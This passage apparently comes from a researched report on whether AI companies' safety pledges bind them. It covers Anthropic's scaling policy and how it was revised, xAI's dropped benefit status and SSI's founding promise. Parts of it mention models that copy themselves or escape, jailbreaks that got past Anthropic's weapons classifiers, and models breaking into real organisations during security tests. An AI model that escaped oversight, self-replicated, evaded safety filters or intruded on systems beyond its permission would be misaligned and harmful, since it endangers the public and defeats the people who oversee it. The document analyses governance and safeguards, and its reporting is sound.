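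Other warnings concern the technology. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and reports its admission that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Yet Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" and quoted the caveat that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve" it. Lawyers put that kind of caveat in every prospectus, so it is almost no evidence of what the founders intended.

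Public benefit status has the clearest legal effect of any part of the structure. Directors must weigh shareholders' interests, the public purpose, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware law doesn't set how much weight each should get, and it protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in the result. In Head Topics' article, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

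Anthropic has promised to report on its performance every year, although Delaware requires a report to shareholders only every two years. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the trust. The company chose the goals and the measures itself.

Going public did make it easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance these interests. In a private Delaware company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% can sue. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard gave before the sale, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and a worried foundation or a moderately rich individual can now buy enough shares to sue.

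## Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic put its promise to pause in writing, whereas people who felt misled about its plans for the frontier had little in writing to cite. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training or releasing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It activated stricter safeguards under the policy in May 2025. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause, having never declared that a model required a pause.

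### Safety levels and the promise

Anthropic's (2023) policy sorted AI models into AI safety levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At each level, Anthropic promised some measures to keep the model from being stolen or escaping, and others to prevent its misuse.

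| Level | Models at this level | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly harmless ones, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time | Security against opportunistic thieves, rules on use, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and run without people | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat, and testing in which experts fail to get seriously dangerous help |
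| ASL-4 | Anthropic promised to define this level before it trained an ASL-3 model | Not yet defined |

Anthropic wrote that under this scheme "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could meet the matching safety requirements. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

Anthropic also described how it would avoid crossing a level by accident. It would test a model each time its "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning while the model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger would begin. If the warning comes at 100 units and the danger begins at 600, a model could show no warning signs at 99 units, but Anthropic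 would test it again at 396 and still have time to stop.

Anthropic pledged to pause training and study the model if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious, but only after writing new tests and amending the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until that level's containment measures were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. A company that wanted only the credit for the pledge would have little reason to discuss how to pay for keeping it, though Anthropic could make this promise without spending anything.

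### Who could change the policy

Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trustees could not block a change. Anthropic had to publish each change before putting it into effect, and it expected most changes to be small, such as adding a level or adjusting a test.

The policy gave no outsider a right to enforce it. Anthropic promised that its contracts with distributors, the companies that resell access to its models, would bind them to the same or similar safety measures. It therefore knew how to make a safety rule enforceable, but it accepted no matching obligation to distributors or anyone else.

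The 2023 policy also had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary commercial competition would not have met this test. A footnote said that it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's language models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

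In October 2024, Anthropic described its revised policy as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still called the original "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But a new footnote, which the summary did not mention, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. That reverses the reasoning of the 2023 footnote.

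### How staff described it, and who relied on it

Anthropic's leaders presented the policy as a commitment that did not depend on what other companies did. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended it in an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Campaigners were then calling for an immediate halt to the development of stronger AI. Hubinger thought their demands lacked a coherent policy and that scaling policies were a better way to get a pause.

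Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, heard much the same from other employees. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls them telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to a standard example of a commitment device, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking about the frontier assurance, which he thought Anthropic had broken. Employees answered that any such promise had been vague, but that the policy was explicit and he should hold the company to it.

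These conversations are better evidence than most recollections, because Habryka quotes a written exchange with Hubinger and many of the people involved could contradict him in the same thread. Hubinger did object, saying he had been answering a claim that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause, and that it "very much did". He said it was a separate question whether the company might later change those conditions. Habryka compared this to assuring a worried LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy committed it never to share private messages, then using another clause to rewrite the policy and sharing them all. The user would feel deceived, even though the assurance had described the policy correctly.

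Outsiders took the pledge at face value. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West describes it as a promise that Anthropic "would stop building" tools it could not control. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at GovAI, also says that the company committed to pause, and that policies of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

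The pledge also affected how people who worried about AI spent their time. Habryka estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into plans built on conditional promises, such as devising the tests that would trigger those promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent scaling policies and now works at Anthropic, disputes this because work on testing began before the policies and had other uses. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true but was surprised by how few details anyone had given about who promised what, or who had acted on it. Nobody in the discussion named a person who joined Anthropic because of the pledge, so its value in recruiting is plausible but undocumented.

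### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having established that the model was dangerous. According to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company applied the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

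The most visible safeguards were classifiers, separate AI programs that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says that engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, that other staff handled complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and that companies selling access to Claude had to run the same classifiers. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this degree of protection without something very like the policy. He was arguing for replacing the policy when he wrote this, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its effects.

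Anthropic has not published the total cost of the safeguards, saying only that it introduced them "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" (Anthropic, 2026). Its researchers had reported in early 2025 that one version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Most customers would barely notice the extra refusals, but the extra computing is a substantial expense for a company whose main cost is computing.

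Habryka doubts that the filters would stop a determined attacker, and estimated that getting around them would take about ten hours. Other commenters replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement had left out of scope. One of them had helped find a method that worked for biology, which took about 40 hours of work and was patched after they reported it. The filters' effectiveness matters for public safety, but their expense is more relevant to intent, and Anthropic accepted that expense as a precaution. Habryka guesses that the policy was behind 15% to 20% of Anthropic's work in this area. This is good evidence that the pledge constrained the company when it could afford to keep it.

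### Changes made just before the threshold

The second major safeguard was security, and Anthropic changed the requirement shortly before having to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, although employees with access to the systems that run a model are among the people best placed to steal it.

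Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a skilled engineer with authorised access be unable to steal a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its main new security measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its servers. The amendment could therefore have been an honest clarification. But in 2023 Anthropic had included industrial spies among the attackers it meant to stop, and spies often recruit insiders. Anthropic settled the ambiguity in its own favour a week before the deadline, which made the requirement much easier to meet.

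Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. Hubinger has denied that it failed to do so. He points to two ASL-4 thresholds in the policy, one for weapons and one for automated AI research, and says Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it. Yet in February 2026 the company described its higher levels as "largely undefined". The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic had defined the abilities that would put a model at ASL-4 but not most of the safeguards such a model would need. The detailed provisions of the 2023 policy had promised only to define the abilities and the tests for them, although readers would have expected more from the short version, which said Anthropic would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

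### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which divided the old list of safeguards into those the company will adopt regardless of its competitors and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it can't meet the industry recommendations alone. It kept a narrower promise to pause, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

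Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself on. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with an outside review in certain circumstances.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan,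 a co-founder, also told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

The impossibility of the safeguards is a strange reason for dropping this promise, because Anthropic had pledged to pause if it couldn't meet its own requirements. In 2023 the company warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs. In 2026 it said it had recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. If so, its leaders had some reason in 2023 to expect that they would one day have to either pause or change the policy, yet they told readers that they would pause.

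That does not prove bad faith. A company can promise to pause, sincerely expect governments to make everyone else pause too, and change its mind when they don't. That expectation was more reasonable in 2023, shortly before Britain held an international summit on AI safety and the White House issued an order on it. But Anthropic did not write that its promise depended on government help.

### Karnofsky's explanation

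Karnofsky published his own account the same day and took significant responsibility for the change. He had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy and joined the company in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, so he has a large financial interest in the company's success, as some critics pointed out.

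He says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He does not say that the company meant the original pledge to be unconditional, and he thinks unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea. But he concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

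His claim about the warning fits the 2024 version much better than the original, whose emergency clause covered only something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. It fits his own writing even better. METR's 2023 introduction to scaling policies suggested that a developer might continue if its rivals' progress was too dangerous and it had tried every other way to stop them, provided it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. A later article by Karnofsky, quoted in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, proposed a clause that would release a company if a less careful competitor was close to overtaking it. Anthropic could have copied such a clause into its first policy but did not.

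Karnofsky also says that in 2023 he already thought no company could protect its models from the best-equipped states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He still thought it was worth agreeing that such protection was desirable and starting work on it, and that people would eventually "figure something out". His account shows that one of the inventors of scaling policies supported a requirement he expected companies to miss in some circumstances, and that he didn't expect them to pause when they did. He wanted companies to feel embarrassed if they fell short of their published standards and to work harder as a result, and he never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal. He was not an Anthropic employee at the time, so his expectations are not evidence of what its founders intended.

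His strongest argument for the change is that the old policy put pressure on the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down on its own, which could have been extremely damaging. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He expects the company to be more honest about risk when it no longer has to stop after admitting that a risk is high.

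This argument also suggests that the pledge was not empty. A company that could easily rewrite its policy would have felt no such pressure, because it could have declared the threshold crossed and amended the policy immediately. Karnofsky and his colleagues evidently expected the pledge to hold unless they took a difficult and public step to change it.

### The critics' replies

One commenter drew the opposite lesson from the pressure Karnofsky described. If the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate a danger, the commenter argued, the company was not fit to govern itself, and it had responded by promising even less. The commenter expected the conflict between safety and revenue to grow, and said Anthropic would now be free to release a dangerous model. Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

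The same commenter objected that uncertainty about risk is a reason for more caution. In 2023 Anthropic had expected clear warning signs, but it found that it could not measure the danger well enough to agree on any, and it then removed the red lines. Karnofsky did not accept that a stricter promise is always safer. He thinks pausing alone today would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he can't specify them confidently enough to commit in advance.

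Habryka agreed with part of the company's case. He had told people for years that protecting models from state-backed hackers was infeasible and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Employees had dismissed this and told him the company was on track. He says some people then made plans assuming China would not be able to steal Anthropic's models. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says that abandoning it was the right decision but that people who break promises should be held accountable.

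His account is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic's staff knew the pledge was for show. The employees he describes were overconfident that the company would meet the requirement. They argued with him about it and told him they were ready to pause if the company failed. If the leadership privately expected to amend the policy instead, it had not told these employees.

### Costly decisions in 2026

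Anthropic gave up more in its dispute with the US Department of Defense than it is known to have given up under the scaling policy. It had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, three days after version 3.0 of the policy appeared, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

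Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation during the litigation. The refusal left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts. That same month, Google accepted "any lawful government purpose" as the limit on its own classified work.

The refusal followed from an earlier rule, but was only loosely connected to the pledge to pause. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to maintain and enforce rules against the most harmful uses of its models, but did not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons. Those limits came from its rules on use and its dealings with the department. The dispute is still strong evidence about the company's leaders, who kept a restriction when a powerful customer threatened to punish them for it. It is also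 harder, given the dispute, to attribute the end of the pause pledge simply to unwillingness to lose money. Karnofsky had been pressing for the policy change since February 2025, and version 3.0 conceded neither of the disputed points, which suggests that Anthropic did not weaken its policy to placate the government, despite the timing.

Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model learns by trial and error. By then the 2023 pledge had been gone for six months, so it can't have required the pause. The incidents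 are the likelier cause, especially as OpenAI paused some of its training that August after a similar incident. Stopping part of the training for a few weeks was also a much smaller sacrifice than the halt of possibly several years that Karnofsky had feared.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

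The commitment went beyond anything Anthropic had previously promised. Version 3.0 required outside review only when models became far more capable, and Karnofsky had defended the delay by arguing that suitable reviewers were hard to find and that the company would have little recourse against an unfair one. Embedded evaluators could make later promises more credible, because outsiders would learn sooner if a company broke one. But Amodei's commitment, like the pledge his company had dropped in February, was a public statement that its maker could withdraw.

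### Whether a policy its author can amend can bind

A company will keep an amendable promise as long as keeping it costs less than changing it. Suppose rewriting a safety policy would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust and departing staff. The company will pay for $200 million filters if the policy requires them, but it will rewrite the policy to avoid a $10 billion pause, unless its leaders feel bound by their word. These figures are invented, but Anthropic behaved in roughly this way, accepting "reasonable costs" in 2025 and amending the policy once it expected a long pause.

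By this reasoning the pledge was partly binding, because breaking it had consequences for Anthropic even though nobody could enforce it. Within the company, Karnofsky spent a year on the change, and he says that "we can revise anytime" doesn't describe his experience at all. Anthropic also had to publish its reasons and face criticism, and it lost some of the goodwill of people like Habryka, who now finds it very hard to have a non-adversarial relationship with the company.

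The commercial cost seems to have been small. Later in 2026, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic had the kind of audience that Schelling thought was necessary for staking a reputation, but the people who cared most about the pledge were researchers and campaigners. They could do little to a company of that size except decline to work for it.

Amending the policy may also be getting easier. Anthropic revised it three times in the 29 months before version 3.0. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. Some of these may be minor, and a policy with fewer firm promises gives Anthropic fewer to break. But Karnofsky hopes for somewhat less friction in future, and asks readers to judge each change on its merits without presuming that loosening a commitment is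 bad. If readers did so, much of what made the original pledge hard to abandon would be gone.

Anthropic could have made the pledge firmer and still kept its ability to correct mistakes. It could have required the trustees' consent for any change that weakened the promise to pause, or a waiting period of several months before such a change took effect. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to consult the trustees and publish a change before implementing it, but did not require it to give anyone the power or the time to stop the change.

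## xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Both had helped start OpenAI, fallen out with Altman, and seen people at a lab argue over what its promises meant. In 2017 Musk had asked for "a firm commitment" and received friendly words instead. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, but the board's legal power could not stop employees who were ready to leave. Both therefore had reason to make their new labs' promises harder to break than OpenAI's had been.

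### xAI's mission and legal form

Nevada's business register dates the formation of X.AI Corp. to 9 March 2023 (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). Musk introduced the company publicly that July and said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued that a very curious AI would probably be safe because it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them. This is a theory about safety and doesn't commit the company to any particular conduct. Almost any AI company could claim the same goal, and it's hard to think of a product or contract that would clearly violate it.

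xAI's legal form committed it to more. Musk set it up as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". As The Decoder explained, the company had to consider everyone it dealt with, including its employees. Nevada law also required it to have an outsider assess its impact every year and to publish a report.

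Few people could have enforced these duties. Nevada's law follows a template, adopted by many American states, that lets only the company, its directors, its shareholders and anyone named in its articles sue over the public purpose. The company owes no damages if it loses, and shareholders can end the status by a two-thirds vote. Musk controlled xAI, so in practice he could largely decide how far the status bound him. The annual report was the most useful requirement, because it would have given outsiders something to criticise.

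### A change xAI did not announce

xAI was no longer a benefit corporation by 9 May 2024, according to TipRanks' *Elon Musk’s xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status*. Ten weeks earlier, Musk had sued OpenAI for the first time, accusing it of putting profits ahead of humanity. He withdrew that suit on 11 June, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Drops Suit Accusing OpenAI of Marring Founding Mission* (2024) reported, and filed the federal case in August. xAI therefore gave up its own public purpose while its founder was in court accusing OpenAI of abandoning one.

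xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known more than a year later, when CNBC reported on the Nevada filings. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays CNBC's findings, adds that xAI never filed a report on its social and environmental impact. It would have owed only one or two, since it was a public benefit corporation for at most fourteen months.

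Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have explained the decision. Later that May, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion, and its investors or their lawyers may have preferred an ordinary company. But Anthropic raised billions as a public benefit corporation, so that status can't have been much of an obstacle to raising money.

MediaPost also reports that a month after dropping its benefit status, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company and its supplier had promised pollution controls, but these were not in place when CNBC published its report, and the NAACP, a civil rights group, accused xAI of violating the Clean Air Act. Had xAI kept its benefit status, it would have had to account for the turbines in its next impact report. The status would not have given Memphis residents a right to sue, and the Clean Air Act applied to xAI with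 or without it.

### What Musk's lawyers told the court

Musk's lawyers were still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation six months after it had dropped that status. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed on 14 November, they called it "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk to help accelerate scientific research via AI" and wrote that it was suing so that AI would develop safely "for all stakeholders and society at large". The complaint was verified, which means someone had sworn that its factual claims were true.

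The same description appears in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following May. CNBC suggested that even Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, did not know about the change. The second filing supports that suggestion less than it seems to because, according to a footnote, the judge's order had limited what the plaintiffs could amend, and they had carried over nearly all of the earlier text.

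OpenAI's lawyers made the same mistake in the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed that April. They called xAI a public benefit corporation, although proof that it no longer was one would have helped them portray Musk as a hypocrite. In May, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI alongside Anthropic as a benefit corporation.

A deliberate lie is unlikely, since anyone could have disproved it by searching a public register. Carelessness is more plausible, but it also counts against xAI. If the public purpose had affected how the company made decisions, someone would probably have told the lawyers it was gone before they cited it in describing xAI to a federal judge.

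Musk had to defend xAI's structure at the 2026 trial, where OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had him confirm that his companies were all for-profit. "There's nothing wrong with having a for-profit organization," Musk answered, according to Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026), adding that "you just can't steal a charity". Savitt asked why he had not started another nonprofit in the eight years since leaving OpenAI, according to AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial* (2026). Musk replied that he thought he had started one with OpenAI, "but they stole it".

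His distinction is reasonable, since nobody donated to xAI and it never promised to be a charity, but it does not explain why xAI took on a public purpose and then dropped it without telling anyone. His record on openness was also mixed. Financial Express' *‘We could all die as a result of AI’* reports that, when asked whether xAI would open-source two recent versions of its chatbot, Grok, he said there were plans to. OpenAI's lawyers took this as a sign that he was not committed to running an open-source company himself.

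### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025 and did not restore its benefit status, TipRanks reported. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in a deal that valued the whole at $1.25 trillion. BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026) found that a Nevada filing names SpaceX as the "managing member" of xAI's holding company, so SpaceX now makes its decisions.

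Musk called the merger "the next book in SpaceX and xAI's mission" (Isidore, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*). He argued that data centres should move into orbit because AI needs more electricity and cooling than the Earth can easily supply. xAI's founding mission was broad enough to include this without amendment. In July, xAI took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

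SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk holds 84% of the votes, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (2026), and directors are negotiating another merger, this time with Tesla. If SpaceX adopted a public purpose now, Musk could remove it without any other shareholder's support.

### "One goal and one product"

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. In its founding statement, SSI called itself a lab "with one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities but does not endanger people. SSI wrote that it would advance AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that its business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg at the time that SSI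 would do nothing else until it had built that product.

This promise is much more definite than xAI's, because an outsider can see whether SSI has released a product. It is harder to tell whether safety is staying ahead. SSI published no research in its first two years, and SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) describes Nvidia's access to SSI's "closely guarded research" as rare.

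The founding statement names no legal structure to hold SSI to its promise. It says that the team, investors and business model "are all aligned", but not what would happen if that changed. SSI is a for-profit company, and nobody appears to have reported that it has public benefit status, an oversight trust or a charter provision limiting its products. The founders may have secured voting control or other protections in private agreements with investors, but those wouldn't require them to keep the promise.

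In 2017 Sutskever preferred a public benefit corporation to an ordinary company for OpenAI, so he knew of the alternative when he apparently chose an ordinary company for SSI in 2024.

The wording also leaves room for change. SSI does not define superintelligence or say how it would establish that one was safe, and "short-term" pressures do not include an investor's wish to be repaid eventually. The statement was also partly meant to recruit staff, since it ends by inviting engineers to join. Sutskever had said in 2016 that openness helped OpenAI recruit.

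### Investors and the first model

SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch. It raised another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue or product, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum. A source told The Information that it was several billion dollars, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Press estimates of about $5 billion would bring the total to $8 billion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist for that total, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives $7 billion.

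Investors were paying for the two years without a product, so going without one was less of a sacrifice than it looks. Singh cites a count of 29 similar research start-ups that together raised $23 billion in two years, though fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. A founder with no interest in safety could have raised money on the same terms and gone just as long without a product.

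SSI's refusal to sell itself is better evidence that its pledge was meant to bind. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025, but Sutskever turned down the approaches and said he wanted to see the work through. Gross left for Meta, as Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* notes, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Unlike DeepMind's founders, he did not hand control to a large technology company and then try to negotiate limits with it. But he may also have expected SSI to be worth far more later, and he could afford to wait because he had an OpenAI stake worth billions.

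Sutskever has since become less sure about having only one product. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was good to be free of day-to-day competition, but that the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because there was a lot of value in powerful AI being out in the world where people could see it. He said he now cared more about releasing AI gradually and in advance. Even if SSI went straight for superintelligence, he expected to release it in stages.

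The second reason is safety, since people may prepare better for a technology they have already encountered. It also suits a company whose investors want a product to sell. In August 2026 Globes reported that some of SSI's backers were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Nobody appears to have reported a release since. In July, the announcement with Nvidia had still described SSI as having "one goal and one product".

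If SSI sells an early model, it will break the 2024 promise as most readers understood it. But Sutskever will have given his reasons in public beforehand, while xAI's change of status became known only when a journalist read the state's records.

### The two labs on the five tests

| Test | xAI | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Private statements | None public on why it adopted or dropped benefit status | None public on why it chose an ordinary company |
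| What the founder gave up | Very little, since Musk kept control | Early revenue and a reported sale to Meta |
| Who could enforce the pledge | Mainly directors and shareholders, until May 2024 | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Escape clauses | A mission too broad to break, and a status shareholders could vote away | No definition of safe superintelligence, and only "short-term" pressures excluded |
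| First costly test | None identified before it dropped the status | Refused a sale, with the question of an early product still open |

xAI did better on enforcement for about a year, since it had a legal duty and SSI apparently had none. Its later conduct makes that duty poor evidence of sincerity. No one has identified a sacrifice that the status was about to demand, and a pledge that its maker drops before it becomes expensive is hard to distinguish from cheap talk. SSI's pledge has no known enforcer, but Sutskever has so far kept it through at least one tempting offer. On the public evidence, he was probably sincere in 2024. There is much less reason to think that xAI's benefit status ever mattered to Musk.

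### Whether experience makes the omission worse

Musk and Sutskever can't say, as OpenAI's founders could in 2015, that they had not thought about enforcement. A sceptic may therefore take their failure to bind themselves at xAI and Safe Superintelligence as stronger evidence that they never meant to be bound.

Invented figures can illustrate the argument. Suppose an outsider thinks a founder has a 50% chance of being sincere, and that 95% of insincere founders leave their pledges unenforceable. If 90% of sincere novices also do so out of ignorance, a novice's unenforceable pledge raises the chance of insincerity only from 50% to 51%, or 95 / (95 + 90). If only 50% of sincere veterans do so, because the rest have learned to use a legal device, a veteran's unenforceable pledge raises the chance to 66%, or 95 / (95 + 50).

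The result depends on what veterans learn. After the failed dismissal of Altman, Sutskever could sincerely have concluded that legal structures do not protect a mission and that keeping control himself would. Musk had sued over a founding promise, and such a lawsuit gives any founder a good reason to avoid promises that a court might enforce. If such lessons lead 80% of sincere veterans to leave their pledges unenforceable, the chance of insincerity is only 54%.

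Distrust of legal structures is only part of the explanation. Either founder could have promised to announce any change to his lab's purpose or structure before making it. Such a promise would have required almost nothing of him, left him in full control and created little risk of a lawsuit. Neither is known to have made one, although OpenAI's donors had complained for years about learning of changes too late.

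## Safety pledges made to governments and the public

Since 2023, many AI companies have also made safety promises jointly, agreeing to nearly identical wording at the same time. Most of the companies were already years old, so these are not founding pledges. But because the companies made nearly the same promises, with no penalties for breaking them, their later conduct is easier to compare than the separate histories of Google and OpenAI.

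### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments that President Biden's administration had negotiated. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. In the official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House wrote that the companies had a "profound obligation to behave responsibly".

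The companies promised to have experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, publish what their models could and couldn't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

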